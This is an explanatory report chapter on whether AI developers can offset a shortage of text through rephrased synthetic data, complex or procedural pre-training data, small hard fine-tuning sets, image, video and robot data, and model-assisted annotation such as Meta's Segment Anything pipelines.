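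Most of the experiments can't separate the two, because their generators had trained on far more text than the learners. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on much more than the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues gave their models, so their multipliers may include knowledge from outside the collection.

Beyond a modest size, larger generators generally don't write better training text, which suggests that knowledge from the teacher is not the main cause. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion model's text was better than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's for questions and answers, and worse for articles. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most instructions, increasing the generator's size beyond about 1 billion parameters didn't help. Learners with 6.2 billion parameters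 averaged 16.9 with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with text from one 27 times larger.

Variety may matter more than size. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical problems, 115 of those written by the Qwen 3 model began the same way. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, repeated its most common opening only three times. SmolLM2 left many solutions incomplete, but models trained on its text did better than those trained on Qwen 3's.

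This evidence favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since even a small generator had seen more text than the learners. More direct tests use a teacher that is no stronger than the student. When Kim and colleagues (2025) distilled a model into one of the same size, the student reached a loss of 3.44, lower than its teacher's 3.71. Without human text in the training mixture, the student's loss was 4.07. However, the 2026 study suggests that this kind of gain overlaps with the gain from ensembles, since an ensemble of such students had almost the same limit (3.32) as an ensemble of ordinary models (3.31).

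Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar, earlier experiment with rephrasing, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a small set of articles totalling 1.3 million tokens. Repeated training on the articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5 per cent. When it also trained on 840 million tokens of its own rephrased versions, accuracy improved by 16.6 per cent. No stronger model helped it, so it must have made better use of the articles. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was too weak to write useful versions, which suggests that the method needs a fairly capable model.

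A model may improve more when trained on its own text than on another model's. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gained most from text it had generated, especially in reasoning and code. How closely the generating model was related to the model being trained predicted the gain better than how strong the generating model was.

Leading developers can therefore expect some benefit from rephrasing their own data, but probably not the 5- to 10-fold gain that Kang and colleagues measured against unfiltered pages. The multipliers of 1.48 to 1.80 are a better guide, though they could be too high because of the outside teacher or too low because larger models gained more. On these figures, rephrasing would postpone a shortage of general text by less than a year. Leading developers may gain more from problems whose answers a program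 can check.

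## Experiments on the complexity of training data

A developer who can't get more text could look for data from which a model learns more per token. In pre-training, this might mean favouring the richest parts of a collection or adding program-generated patterns. In fine-tuning, it might mean using a few hard problems instead of many easy ones. Researchers have tried all of these since 2025, and they first needed a way to measure how complex a dataset is.

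### Measuring complexity

The usual tool is gzip, a file-compression program. When a stretch of three or more characters repeats one that appeared recently in the file, gzip replaces it with a pointer to the earlier copy. The table shows the result of this step for three 43-character strings.

| String | Pieces left |
|---|---|
| abababab… | 3 (two letters and one pointer) |
| the dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog | 23 (19 characters and four pointers) |
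| xkqjvzmbwtpfyhdgcrulnoesaikwztbqvjxpomhefyd | 43 (no pointers) |

In its second step, gzip gives the most frequent pieces the shortest codes. Researchers then report the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a higher percentage means more complex data.

If complexity is measured as randomness, a random string, such as a record of coin tosses, scores highest even though it has no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this problem using rules that update a row of cells, each 0 or 1, based only on each cell's current value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the loss fell almost immediately. Rule 30 produces chaos, and the loss never fell. Rule 54 mixes order and disorder, and the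 loss kept falling as training continued. Rule 54 therefore had by far the highest epiplexity, the team's measure of learnable structure, although rule 30's output was the most random.

Harder data can teach a model more, even when it contains the same facts. Researchers trained one model on records of chess games that listed the moves before the final board, and another on records that showed the final board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the second model had a higher loss. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models to judge which side was ahead, the second was clearly more accurate. The two models did equally well on chess puzzles.

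Developers can need more training data when that data is more complex. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated training sets from artificial grammars of varying complexity. As the data became harder to compress, the best use of a fixed amount of compute shifted from larger models towards more training tokens.

### Training on cellular automata

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) tested whether a language model can learn something useful from data that contains no language. The data came from neural cellular automata, which are similar to the Game of Life but use a small neural network as the update rule.

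1. Fill a grid of 12 by 12 cells with random digits from 0 to 9.
2. Give a small neural network random weights. From the digits in a cell and its eight neighbours, it computes the cell's next digit. Nobody trains this network, and its weights stay the same for the whole sequence.
3. Update every cell at once, and repeat to get a series of grids.
4. Compress the series with gzip, and keep it only if the compressed version is more than 50 per cent of the original size.
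5. Cut each grid into 36 squares of two cells by two. A square can have 10,000 different contents, and each of these is one token. Write out the grids in order, with markers between them, up to 2,048 tokens, which is about 53 grids.

Each sequence comes from a new random network, so memorising earlier sequences helps little. To predict the next token, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids in the same sequence. An ordinary processor can generate the whole dataset within minutes.

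The team trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, in a stage called pre-pre-training, and then trained them on text as usual. The largest experiment used 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. The 3-billion-parameter model had 6 per cent lower final perplexity than one trained without the automata, and it needed 1.6 times fewer tokens to match that model's final result. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had 4 per cent lower perplexity and needed 1.3 times fewer tokens.

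Pre-pre-training on automata also worked better than pre-pre-training on ordinary text, even when the text stage had 1.6 billion tokens. The automata lowered perplexity by 5 per cent and made training 1.4 times faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text mostly teaches shallow patterns, such as which words occur together, while each automaton sequence requires the model to infer a new rule.

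The gains on tests of skill were smaller. On school mathematics problems, the share a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and the share it solved in a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent. Programming did not improve significantly. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent, but the score with one attempt did not improve.

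The best level of complexity depended on what the model would learn next. Models later trained on code did best when they first trained on fairly simple automata, which gzip compressed to between 30 and 40 per cent of their size. More complex automata were better for web text and mathematics. The corpora differed in the same way, as gzip compressed the code to 32 per cent of its size and the web text and mathematics to between 60 and 70 per cent. Extra automaton data kept helping when each cell had only two possible states, but the benefit levelled off with ten or 15 states, so more variety within the automata was not always better.

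### Sorting, brackets, music and proteins

Even simpler programs can produce a similar effect. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, or merging two lists. After 2.1 million tokens of this, a small model needed 55 per cent of the usual web text to reach the same loss. The figure was 67 per cent for code and 86 per cent for mathematics, which took 10.4 million procedural tokens.

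The structure of the data seems to matter. On small algorithmic tasks, shuffling the tokens within each sequence removed the benefit. Training on nested brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 11 to 98 per cent, probably because both tasks require looking back for a specific item.

The savings were smaller in a larger experiment. A model with 1.3 billion parameters still needed 66 per cent of the web text and 75 per cent of the code, although the team had given it far more procedural data (82 million tokens).

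Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, compared a wider range of sources. They trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Grammars, music and moderately complex automata lowered the loss most, and in the best cases a model needed only about 60 per cent as many tokens as usual. Very noisy automata gave an early advantage that disappeared by 220 million tokens of text. Protein sequences helped about as little as random numbers did.

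Two of the team's results count against using such data as a substitute for text. The lower loss did not consistently improve scores on language tests. Models that began with English Wikipedia also did far better than those that began with any of the artificial or non-linguistic data, even though two thirds of the later text was in other languages.

### Whether the gains last

It is odd that random numbers helped, since they contain nothing to learn. Perhaps almost any preliminary training moves a model's parameters away from poor starting values. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this idea on the automata in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). They reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity with the original settings, then drew the starting values of the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model, from a much narrower range. The models trained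 with and without automata both improved, but the one without improved more, which closed the gap between them.

With well-chosen starting values, training on automata and brackets still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. In these experiments, the compute used for artificial data came on top of the compute used for text. When total compute was fixed, using part of it for artificial data never lowered the loss, and even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating that text worked better. The models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once training switched to text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this but did not make the models significantly better at predicting text.

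Stern and colleagues also found a possible reason why ordinary text did so badly in the comparison with automata. Earlier experimenters had trained on the text in a separate preliminary stage, then reset the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) before the main training. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the text-trained model worse. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, models trained on preliminary text ended at a perplexity of 14.66 or 14.69, and models trained without it ended at 14.66, so the extra text brought no benefit.

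*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The team trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, in most cases after a short stage of training on interleaved brackets. The brackets raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points for the smallest models and by 1.3 points for those with 3 billion parameters, where they also saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. An equally long preliminary stage on ordinary text made little difference. The brackets still helped at 7 billion parameters, but the team had the resources to test only one text mixture at that size.

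Training on brackets did not help with every data mixture. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gained nothing from it on the mixture used for Olmo 3. The team found that benchmark scores improved only after training on tasks that made a model better at retrieving information from much earlier in a text.

Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values, so Stern and colleagues' objection could apply to their results too. Lee and colleagues tried one alternative set, and the automata still did better, but this was not the set that closed the gap. Much of the reported improvement in loss probably makes up for poor starting values, which the developer of a leading model would already have tuned. A small gain in retrieval might remain with well-tuned starting values.

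The table converts the published savings into time, assuming data needs double every year. The figures in brackets are based on the assumption that the 21 billion tokens were saved from a run of 100 billion.

| Preliminary data | Text in the experiment | Data multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lists and similar tasks, small model | 655 million tokens | 1.8 | 10 months |
| Merging lists, 1.3 billion parameters | 6.6 billion | 1.5 | 7 months |
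| Automata, 3 billion parameters | 98 billion | 1.6 | 8 months |
| Brackets, 3 billion parameters | 100 billion | 1.3 | 4 months |
| Automata or brackets, tuned starting values | 1 billion | about 1 | none |

These experiments are all far smaller than the training of a leading model. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 330 times as many as in the longest run here. The benefit at that scale depends heavily on whether preliminary training saves a fixed share of the text or a fixed number of tokens. If training on brackets first always saves a fifth of the text, it would postpone a shortage by four months at any scale. If it saves 21 billion tokens once, the delay for a model of DeepSeek's size would be about eight hours. Lee and colleagues saw the speed-up grow during their 98-billion-token run, which favours a fixed share, but Stern and colleagues found that the benefit faded as the amount of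 text increased.

### Choosing and generating data by epiplexity

Developers could also use a measure of complexity to choose among the texts they already have. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) divided a large public collection into sources such as scientific papers and code. During training, their program fitted a scaling law to the loss on each source, used it to predict how much more structure the model could learn from that source, and drew more text from the sources where it predicted the most.

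This raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens, from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent across ten tests. The best earlier selection method, which favours sources whose loss is falling fast, reached 42.8. The gain is small and may depend on the data collection. On the Pile, an older collection, a model trained only on the largest source, ordinary web text, beat the best earlier method.

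The team also tried to generate text with high epiplexity. They took two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and had one write text for the other to learn from. They rewarded the writer when a new batch lowered the learner's loss on all the text it had written so far. Two simpler rewards failed. Rewarding predictable text made the writer repeat itself constantly, and rewarding only the learner's progress on the latest batch made the writer's text drift towards noise.

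After training on the high-epiplexity text, the learner's average score on seven language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7. However, text from a writer that had received no rewards raised it to 76.0, so three quarters of the gain was unrelated to epiplexity. All the learners also got worse at predicting ordinary text. For now, epiplexity is more useful for explaining differences in data quality than for producing better data.

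### Small sets of hard problems

In fine-tuning, a small amount of good data can sometimes replace a large amount. The *K2-Horizon* team used 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites 2025 work in which fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen solutions substantially improved a model's reasoning. In extreme cases ten solutions were enough, and adding more sometimes made the model worse.

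Researchers often pick hard and varied problems for these sets, but the length of the worked solutions may matter more than the difficulty of the problems, according to a finding cited in the survey. Long solutions show more intermediate steps, which may be what the model learns from. Better selection also brings only modest gains. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) describes a method that uses the opening steps of solutions to pick difficult and varied ones. It beat other selection methods by at most 1.7 per cent on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

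Small training sets work best when the model's pre-training covered the subject well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports reinforcement learning with only eight training problems. Qwen models, which were pre-trained on a lot of relevant material, then solved new problems in mathematics and science. They failed on new problems about graphs (networks of points and links), where their pre-training was weaker, and Llama models failed in all three subjects. In mathematics, the Llama model's score on the training problems rose quickly, but its written reasoning often didn't support its answers, which suggests that it had memorised them.

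Even when small training sets work, they may teach a model how to present a solution more than how to reason. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 100 examples are enough to teach a model the format and style of a good solution, but its reasoning keeps improving with more data.

A small set of hard problems can therefore replace many demonstrations, but not the pre-training that gave the model its knowledge. This makes such sets most useful when data is plentiful but little of it is high quality. A company can afford to pay experts for a thousand excellent solutions in a field already covered widely in its model's pre-training data.

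## Experiments with images, video and robot data

Developers who run short of text can still train on images, audio, video and robot data. There is strong evidence that this gives a model abilities that text can't supply, such as reading a chart or picking up a cup. Some people also argue that it improves the model's reasoning in general, including about things it has only read about. That would matter more for when AGI arrives, but the evidence for it is thin.

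### How many tokens images, video and sound could supply

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, compared with 510 trillion tokens of raw text. They counted an image, or a second of video, as roughly 30 tokens, which implies 45 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses 22 tokens instead and estimates much less video, about 10 trillion seconds, along with about 10 trillion images. Together these add only about 400 trillion tokens. Public audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion.

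If a token of image or video data were worth as much as a token of raw web text, and data needs doubled each year, images and video would postpone a shortage by 10 months on the lower estimate and about two years on the higher one. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that these stocks were too small to prevent a data bottleneck.

But the number of tokens in a video depends mostly on how a developer encodes it. Ten trillion seconds is about 2.8 billion hours, and at 22 tokens per second each hour comes to 79,200 tokens. Chameleon-34B, a model from Meta, uses 1,024 tokens per image, so at one image per second an hour comes to 3.7 million. The table adds two extremes: a plain transcript of someone talking without a break at 150 words a minute, and an encoding of all 24 frames in every second.

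| Encoding | Tokens per hour | Tokens in 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of continuous speech | 12,000 | 33 trillion |
| 22 tokens per second | 79,200 | 220 trillion |
| One frame per second, 1,024 tokens each | 3.7 million | 10,000 trillion |
| 24 frames per second, 1,024 tokens each | 88 million | 246,000 trillion |

The third row counts more tokens than the second for the same video, which makes the stock appear to last five and a half years longer. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so most of the extra tokens carry little information. Only the transcript row is measured in ordinary text tokens, and even if every video were full of speech, the transcripts would hold only about as much text as DeepSeek used for one model.

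Allowing for this uncertainty, Epoch AI estimated that there would be 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens, including text. Its example for the top of the range assumes 100 tokens per image, a data stock that doubles by 2030, and ten passes over the data left after filtering.

Scientific data is even more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of at least 2 million terabytes of new genetic data a year by 2025, more than a thousand times the plain text in Google's index. But the protein sequences Veitsman and colleagues tried were of little use for learning language.

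### How one model takes in several kinds of data

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, so it can process an image if something converts the image into lists of the same length. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) used a simple method for this conversion in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*.

1. Resize the image to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches.
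3. Describe each patch by its 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3), and multiply these by a table of learned weights to get a list as long as the one for a text token.
4. Place the patches in the sequence with the text, and train the model to predict the text.

This is early fusion, in which one network handles both words and patches from the first layer onward. In late fusion, a separate network processes the image first and passes its results to the language model. Late fusion is common because developers can attach an existing image network to an existing language model.

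The team trained 457 models from scratch, with up to 4 billion active parameters and up to 400 billion tokens. They found that late fusion had no inherent advantage over early fusion, which did slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory.

The Chinchilla formula fitted the results, and average loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.049, almost the same as the −0.048 for GPT-3 on text alone. The team's exponents for each kind of data imply that a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce loss by about a quarter on image captions and by just under a fifth on plain text.

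For ordinary early-fusion models, the best amount of training data grew roughly as the square root of compute, as it does for text. For mixture-of-experts models, it grew as compute to the power 0.656. If compute grows fourfold a year, these models would need about 2.5 times as much data each year, rather than twice as much. The models tested were small, but most leading open models are mixtures of experts. They may need more data than the square-root rule implies, so data could run out sooner.

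### Where kinds of data help each other and where they compete

A model has a limited number of parameters, and whatever it uses to recognise textures is unavailable for storing facts. It may also learn something from one kind of data that helps with another. Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta put both effects into one formula in 2023. For an even mixture of two kinds of data, it is

L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

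L₁ and L₂ are the losses the model would reach on each kind of data separately. C is the largest reduction in loss that combining the two kinds can give, and the last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Combining the same two kinds of data can therefore raise the loss in a small model and lower it in a large one. The best example is speech and text, where Epoch AI cites evidence that training on both beats training on either alone, and that the benefit seems to grow with scale.

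Shukor and colleagues found signs of competition between images and text. Mixture-of-experts models did much better than ordinary models that took the same amount of compute to run. The experts tended to specialise in either images or text, especially in the first and last layers. Yet models that learned where to send each token did better than models with a fixed rule that sent images to one set of experts and text to another. Sharing some experts between images and text is therefore probably useful.

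Tong and colleagues also trained models from scratch on text, images and video in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). They found that vision needs considerably more data than language for a model of a given size, and that a mixture-of-experts architecture reduces this imbalance. They describe visual and language data as complementary.

None of this shows that training on images improves a model's reasoning about text. Scaling laws measure loss on captions and documents, and a model can get better at predicting captions without getting better at algebra. The right experiment would hold the amount of text fixed, add images, and test the model on text-only reasoning problems. Epoch AI says research on this kind of transfer is scarce and doesn't assume the transfer will happen.

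While text is still plentiful, adding images also means training on less of it. Each image token takes as much compute to train on as a text token, and Epoch AI found that images made up 10 to 40 per cent of the data for existing multimodal models. At a fixed training budget and model size, a share of 30 per cent leaves 30 per cent less text, a loss equal to about six months of growth in text data. That loss is reasonable if the model needs to process images, but harder to justify if the only aim is better reasoning, unless text has already run out.

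### Learning from video with little robot data

A model might learn how objects move from unlabelled video. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is the best-known attempt. The team hid parts of each video and trained the model to predict them from the rest. The model predicts an abstract summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels, so it does not have to predict details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

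The team trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the model's summary changes when a robot arm makes a given movement. The team supplied each goal as a picture. The system predicts the results of many possible movements and picks those whose outcome is closest to the picture. The arm makes the first of these movements, and the system plans again.

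The system picked up unfamiliar objects and placed them elsewhere in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The tasks were simple, though, and the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate steps to guide the arm through the longer ones. A 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

This is good evidence that video can replace much of the robot data needed for a new physical skill. It provides almost no evidence about general reasoning, which the team wasn't trying to improve this way.

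### How far robot data scales

Most robots that handle objects have learned from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says that a person usually guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone by collecting more demonstrations.

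The variety of robot demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. Lin, Hu and colleagues recorded over 40,000 demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Performance in new places rose as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data, while more repetitions with the same object soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots to succeed at two tasks about 90 per cent of the time in unfamiliar rooms.

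Physical Intelligence reached a similar conclusion with π0.5, a model for household robots. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with much more data of other kinds. In new homes, the model did nearly as well as one trained in those homes. Another company, Generalist AI, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. It also reported that errors in predicting a robot's next action kept falling as the hours increased.

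The table puts these collections on one scale, using 22 tokens per second.

| Collection | Hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, robot recordings | 62 | 5 million |
| π0.5, mobile robots in homes | 400 | 32 million |
| Generalist AI, 2025 | 270,000 | 21 billion |
| V-JEPA 2, internet video | 1 million | 79 billion |
| All web video, by Epoch AI's count | 2.8 billion | 220 trillion |

Robot data is therefore scarcer than text, but companies can pay people to record more. Ten thousand people operating robots for 2,000 hours a year would record 20 million hours, 74 times Generalist AI's collection. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $400 million, which is small compared with what leading companies spend on chips. The robots would cost extra, and the recordings would need to come from many different places to be of much use.

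Each new robot may also need less data than the last. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a model small enough to run on the robot can adapt to an entirely new body with a few hours of data. The company also generates some of its data. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes how the language model Gemini 4 Argon turned one real scene into thousands of training simulations.

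### LeCun's argument that text is too thin

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that no amount of text will produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second. That is some 50 times as much data as the largest language models of the time were trained on. He adds that writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as what happens to a cup pushed off a table. He thinks this is why AI passed bar exams before any robot could clear a dinner table.

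The calculation is weaker than it looks, because the child sees either far more data than a model reads or far less, depending on how one encodes the images. LeCun has also used 2 megabytes a second, which gives the child 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly less than the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes in DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens at four bytes each. At Epoch AI's 22 tokens per second, those 16,000 hours are only 1.3 billion tokens, about 26,000 times fewer than DeepSeek used. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is true, but it makes the number of bytes a poor measure of what the child learns. People blind from birth also grow up to reason as well as anyone else, though they have touch and hearing.

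His second point is better, since physical common sense may well be a gap in coverage that more text can't fill. The main reply to it is that models trained mainly on text have since achieved results that shouldn't have been possible if text were too limited to teach abstract reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

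General models have begun to control robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, by specifying exact gripper positions, briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. This counts somewhat against LeCun's view, but OpenAI's models also train on images, so the result doesn't isolate what text alone can do.

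The detailed scores give LeCun more support. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but badly on tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite pattern. So LeCun seems to have been wrong about abstract reasoning but at least partly right about physical skill.

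### Sight and movement in late 2026

Vision remains the weakest of the basic abilities that Kelly and colleagues tested. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. That share depends partly on how many visual questions the test contains, and the team built it from questions that at least one model had failed.

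Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text. This suggests that the models often lose the relevant detail before they start to reason. If so, better image data or a finer encoding would help more than longer reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has another 2,876 visual questions that are easy for ordinary people, also found consistent weaknesses in the models. The paper recommends using such results to decide which kinds of training data to collect.

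Robots trained for a particular job now do it fairly well. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Infobae reports that a humanoid robot running it sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, with a 96 per cent success rate. If that rate is per bracket and the robot corrected no errors, it would fill a tray of ten correctly only about two times in three. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a DeepMind director expects the remaining 4 per cent to be difficult, and the company's head of robotics acknowledges a trade-off between accuracy at one job and the ability to do many.

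General-purpose models can do more kinds of task, but less reliably. In November 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. The usual difficulty was closing the robot's fingers around an object.

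Longer jobs are harder still. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công* describes a test called Robots' Last Exam, in which Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate steps. It finished 5 of 16 whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café, when using grippers that could float freely. None of the nine models tested finished a whole job with a realistic robot body.

More data may not be the quickest fix for all of this. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, real robot arms controlled by Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. After engineers changed the control software so that the model could send several commands at once, the arms succeeded every time, in a quarter of the time, with the same model and no new training data.

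### Definitions of AGI for which this data matters

If AGI means matching skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, robot data hardly affects when it arrives. Vision matters more because office work involves reading screens, plans and charts, and an engineer who misreads one drawing in ten is of little use. For this work, developers need images with better quality and coverage more than they need trillions of additional ones.

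*A Definition of AGI* gives visual and auditory processing 10 points each out of 100 and doesn't score movement. A model could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and still fall short of AGI because it miscounts objects in an image.

OpenAI's older definition of AGI includes physical work, because it requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under such a definition, the date AGI arrives could well depend on the collection of robot data. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the obstacles that experts described in interviews will probably take many years, perhaps decades, to overcome. They include jobs that last for hours and robots that break down.

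AI that speeds up AI research needs very little image, video or robot data, since most AI research is done in code. Other sciences depend more on laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of research and development will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, so an AI that counts as AGI for digital work could still have to wait for people to run its experiments.

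## Production records: automated annotation and the human work that remains

Developers have long paid people to label training data, for instance to outline cars in photographs or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Models now do much of this work. Records of working systems show fairly well how much human time this saves and which tasks still need people.

### Labelling images with Segment Anything

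Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) find the set of pixels that belong to an object in an image, known as a mask. Masks are rare on the web, so Meta had to make its own, and *Segment Anything* (2023) describes the three stages it used.

1. Annotators clicked on an object, an early version of SAM drew a mask, and the annotators corrected it. Meta retrained the model six times on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14.
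2. Software filled in the easy masks, and annotators labelled whatever was left. These objects were harder, so the average time rose to 34 seconds again.
3. The model labelled 11 million images on its own, producing 1.1 billion masks. People had helped to make only 10.2 million.

To test quality, the team asked professional annotators to correct about 50,000 automatic masks. In 94 per cent of cases, the original and corrected masks overlapped by more than 90 per cent of their combined area. Two people labelling the same object usually reach 85 to 91 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the annotators started from its masks and may have left small errors uncorrected.

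*SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video. Annotation time per frame fell from 37.8 seconds to 4.5 because annotators had to edit only about a fifth of the frames. For its test sets, the team went back to the slow method so that SAM 2's errors would not affect the results.

SAM 3 takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and finds every object that fits it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team labelled the model's training images.

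1. A model captions the image, and another model extracts phrases from the caption. The system also adds phrases for similar things that are absent, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese.
2. SAM 3 draws a mask around every object that seems to fit a phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A verifier checks whether any matching object still lacks a mask.
5. People add the missing masks.

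At first, people did all the checking, and this phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Meta then used the human checkers' answers to train two versions of its Llama 3.2 model as verifiers, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. Later, the team ran the system without people and generated another 1.4 billion masks.

The verifiers were about as accurate as a person. On mask quality, they agreed with the majority vote of several people 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one person. On whether any object lacked a mask, the figures were 81.1 per cent for the verifiers and 81.8 per cent for one person. Both human scores are well below 100 per cent, so people evidently disagree often about these labels.

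The team also timed four ways of labelling pictures of food and drink, a subject it had not trained SAM 3 or the verifiers on.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws every mask | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
| A person corrects SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check and correct in separate steps | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models check and people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

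The full system was four times as fast as drawing by hand, but SAM 3's masks account for only 4 of the 67 seconds saved. Dividing the human work into simpler steps saved 36 seconds, and the AI verifiers saved 27. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) reports that the system is about five times faster than people when the object is absent and 36 per cent faster when it is present. Those figures compare the last two rows of the table.

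The averages are for a mix in which 88.5 per cent of phrases name something absent, as in Meta's main dataset. When the object was present, the full system was only 1.6 times as fast as drawing by hand, and the share of human time spent on these cases rose from 30 per cent at the start to 77 per cent at the end. If the absent cases took no time, the average would still be 17 seconds.

Model assistance can also slow annotators down. In video, those who started from SAM 3's proposals took 40 per cent longer per phrase than those who started without them, but found 9 per cent more objects.

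Human-checked labels also improved models more than automatic ones did. Carion and colleagues trained test models on different mixtures of data and scored them on a scale where people reach about 73. Models trained only on existing public datasets scored 24. Adding automatic labels raised the score to 33, adding human-checked labels raised it to 46, and adding both raised it to 47.

Automation did better in a separate experiment on food and drink, where labels checked only by models eventually worked about as well as labels checked by people, as long as the team mixed in human-checked data from other subjects. People may therefore not have to label data for every new subject once they have labelled enough others.

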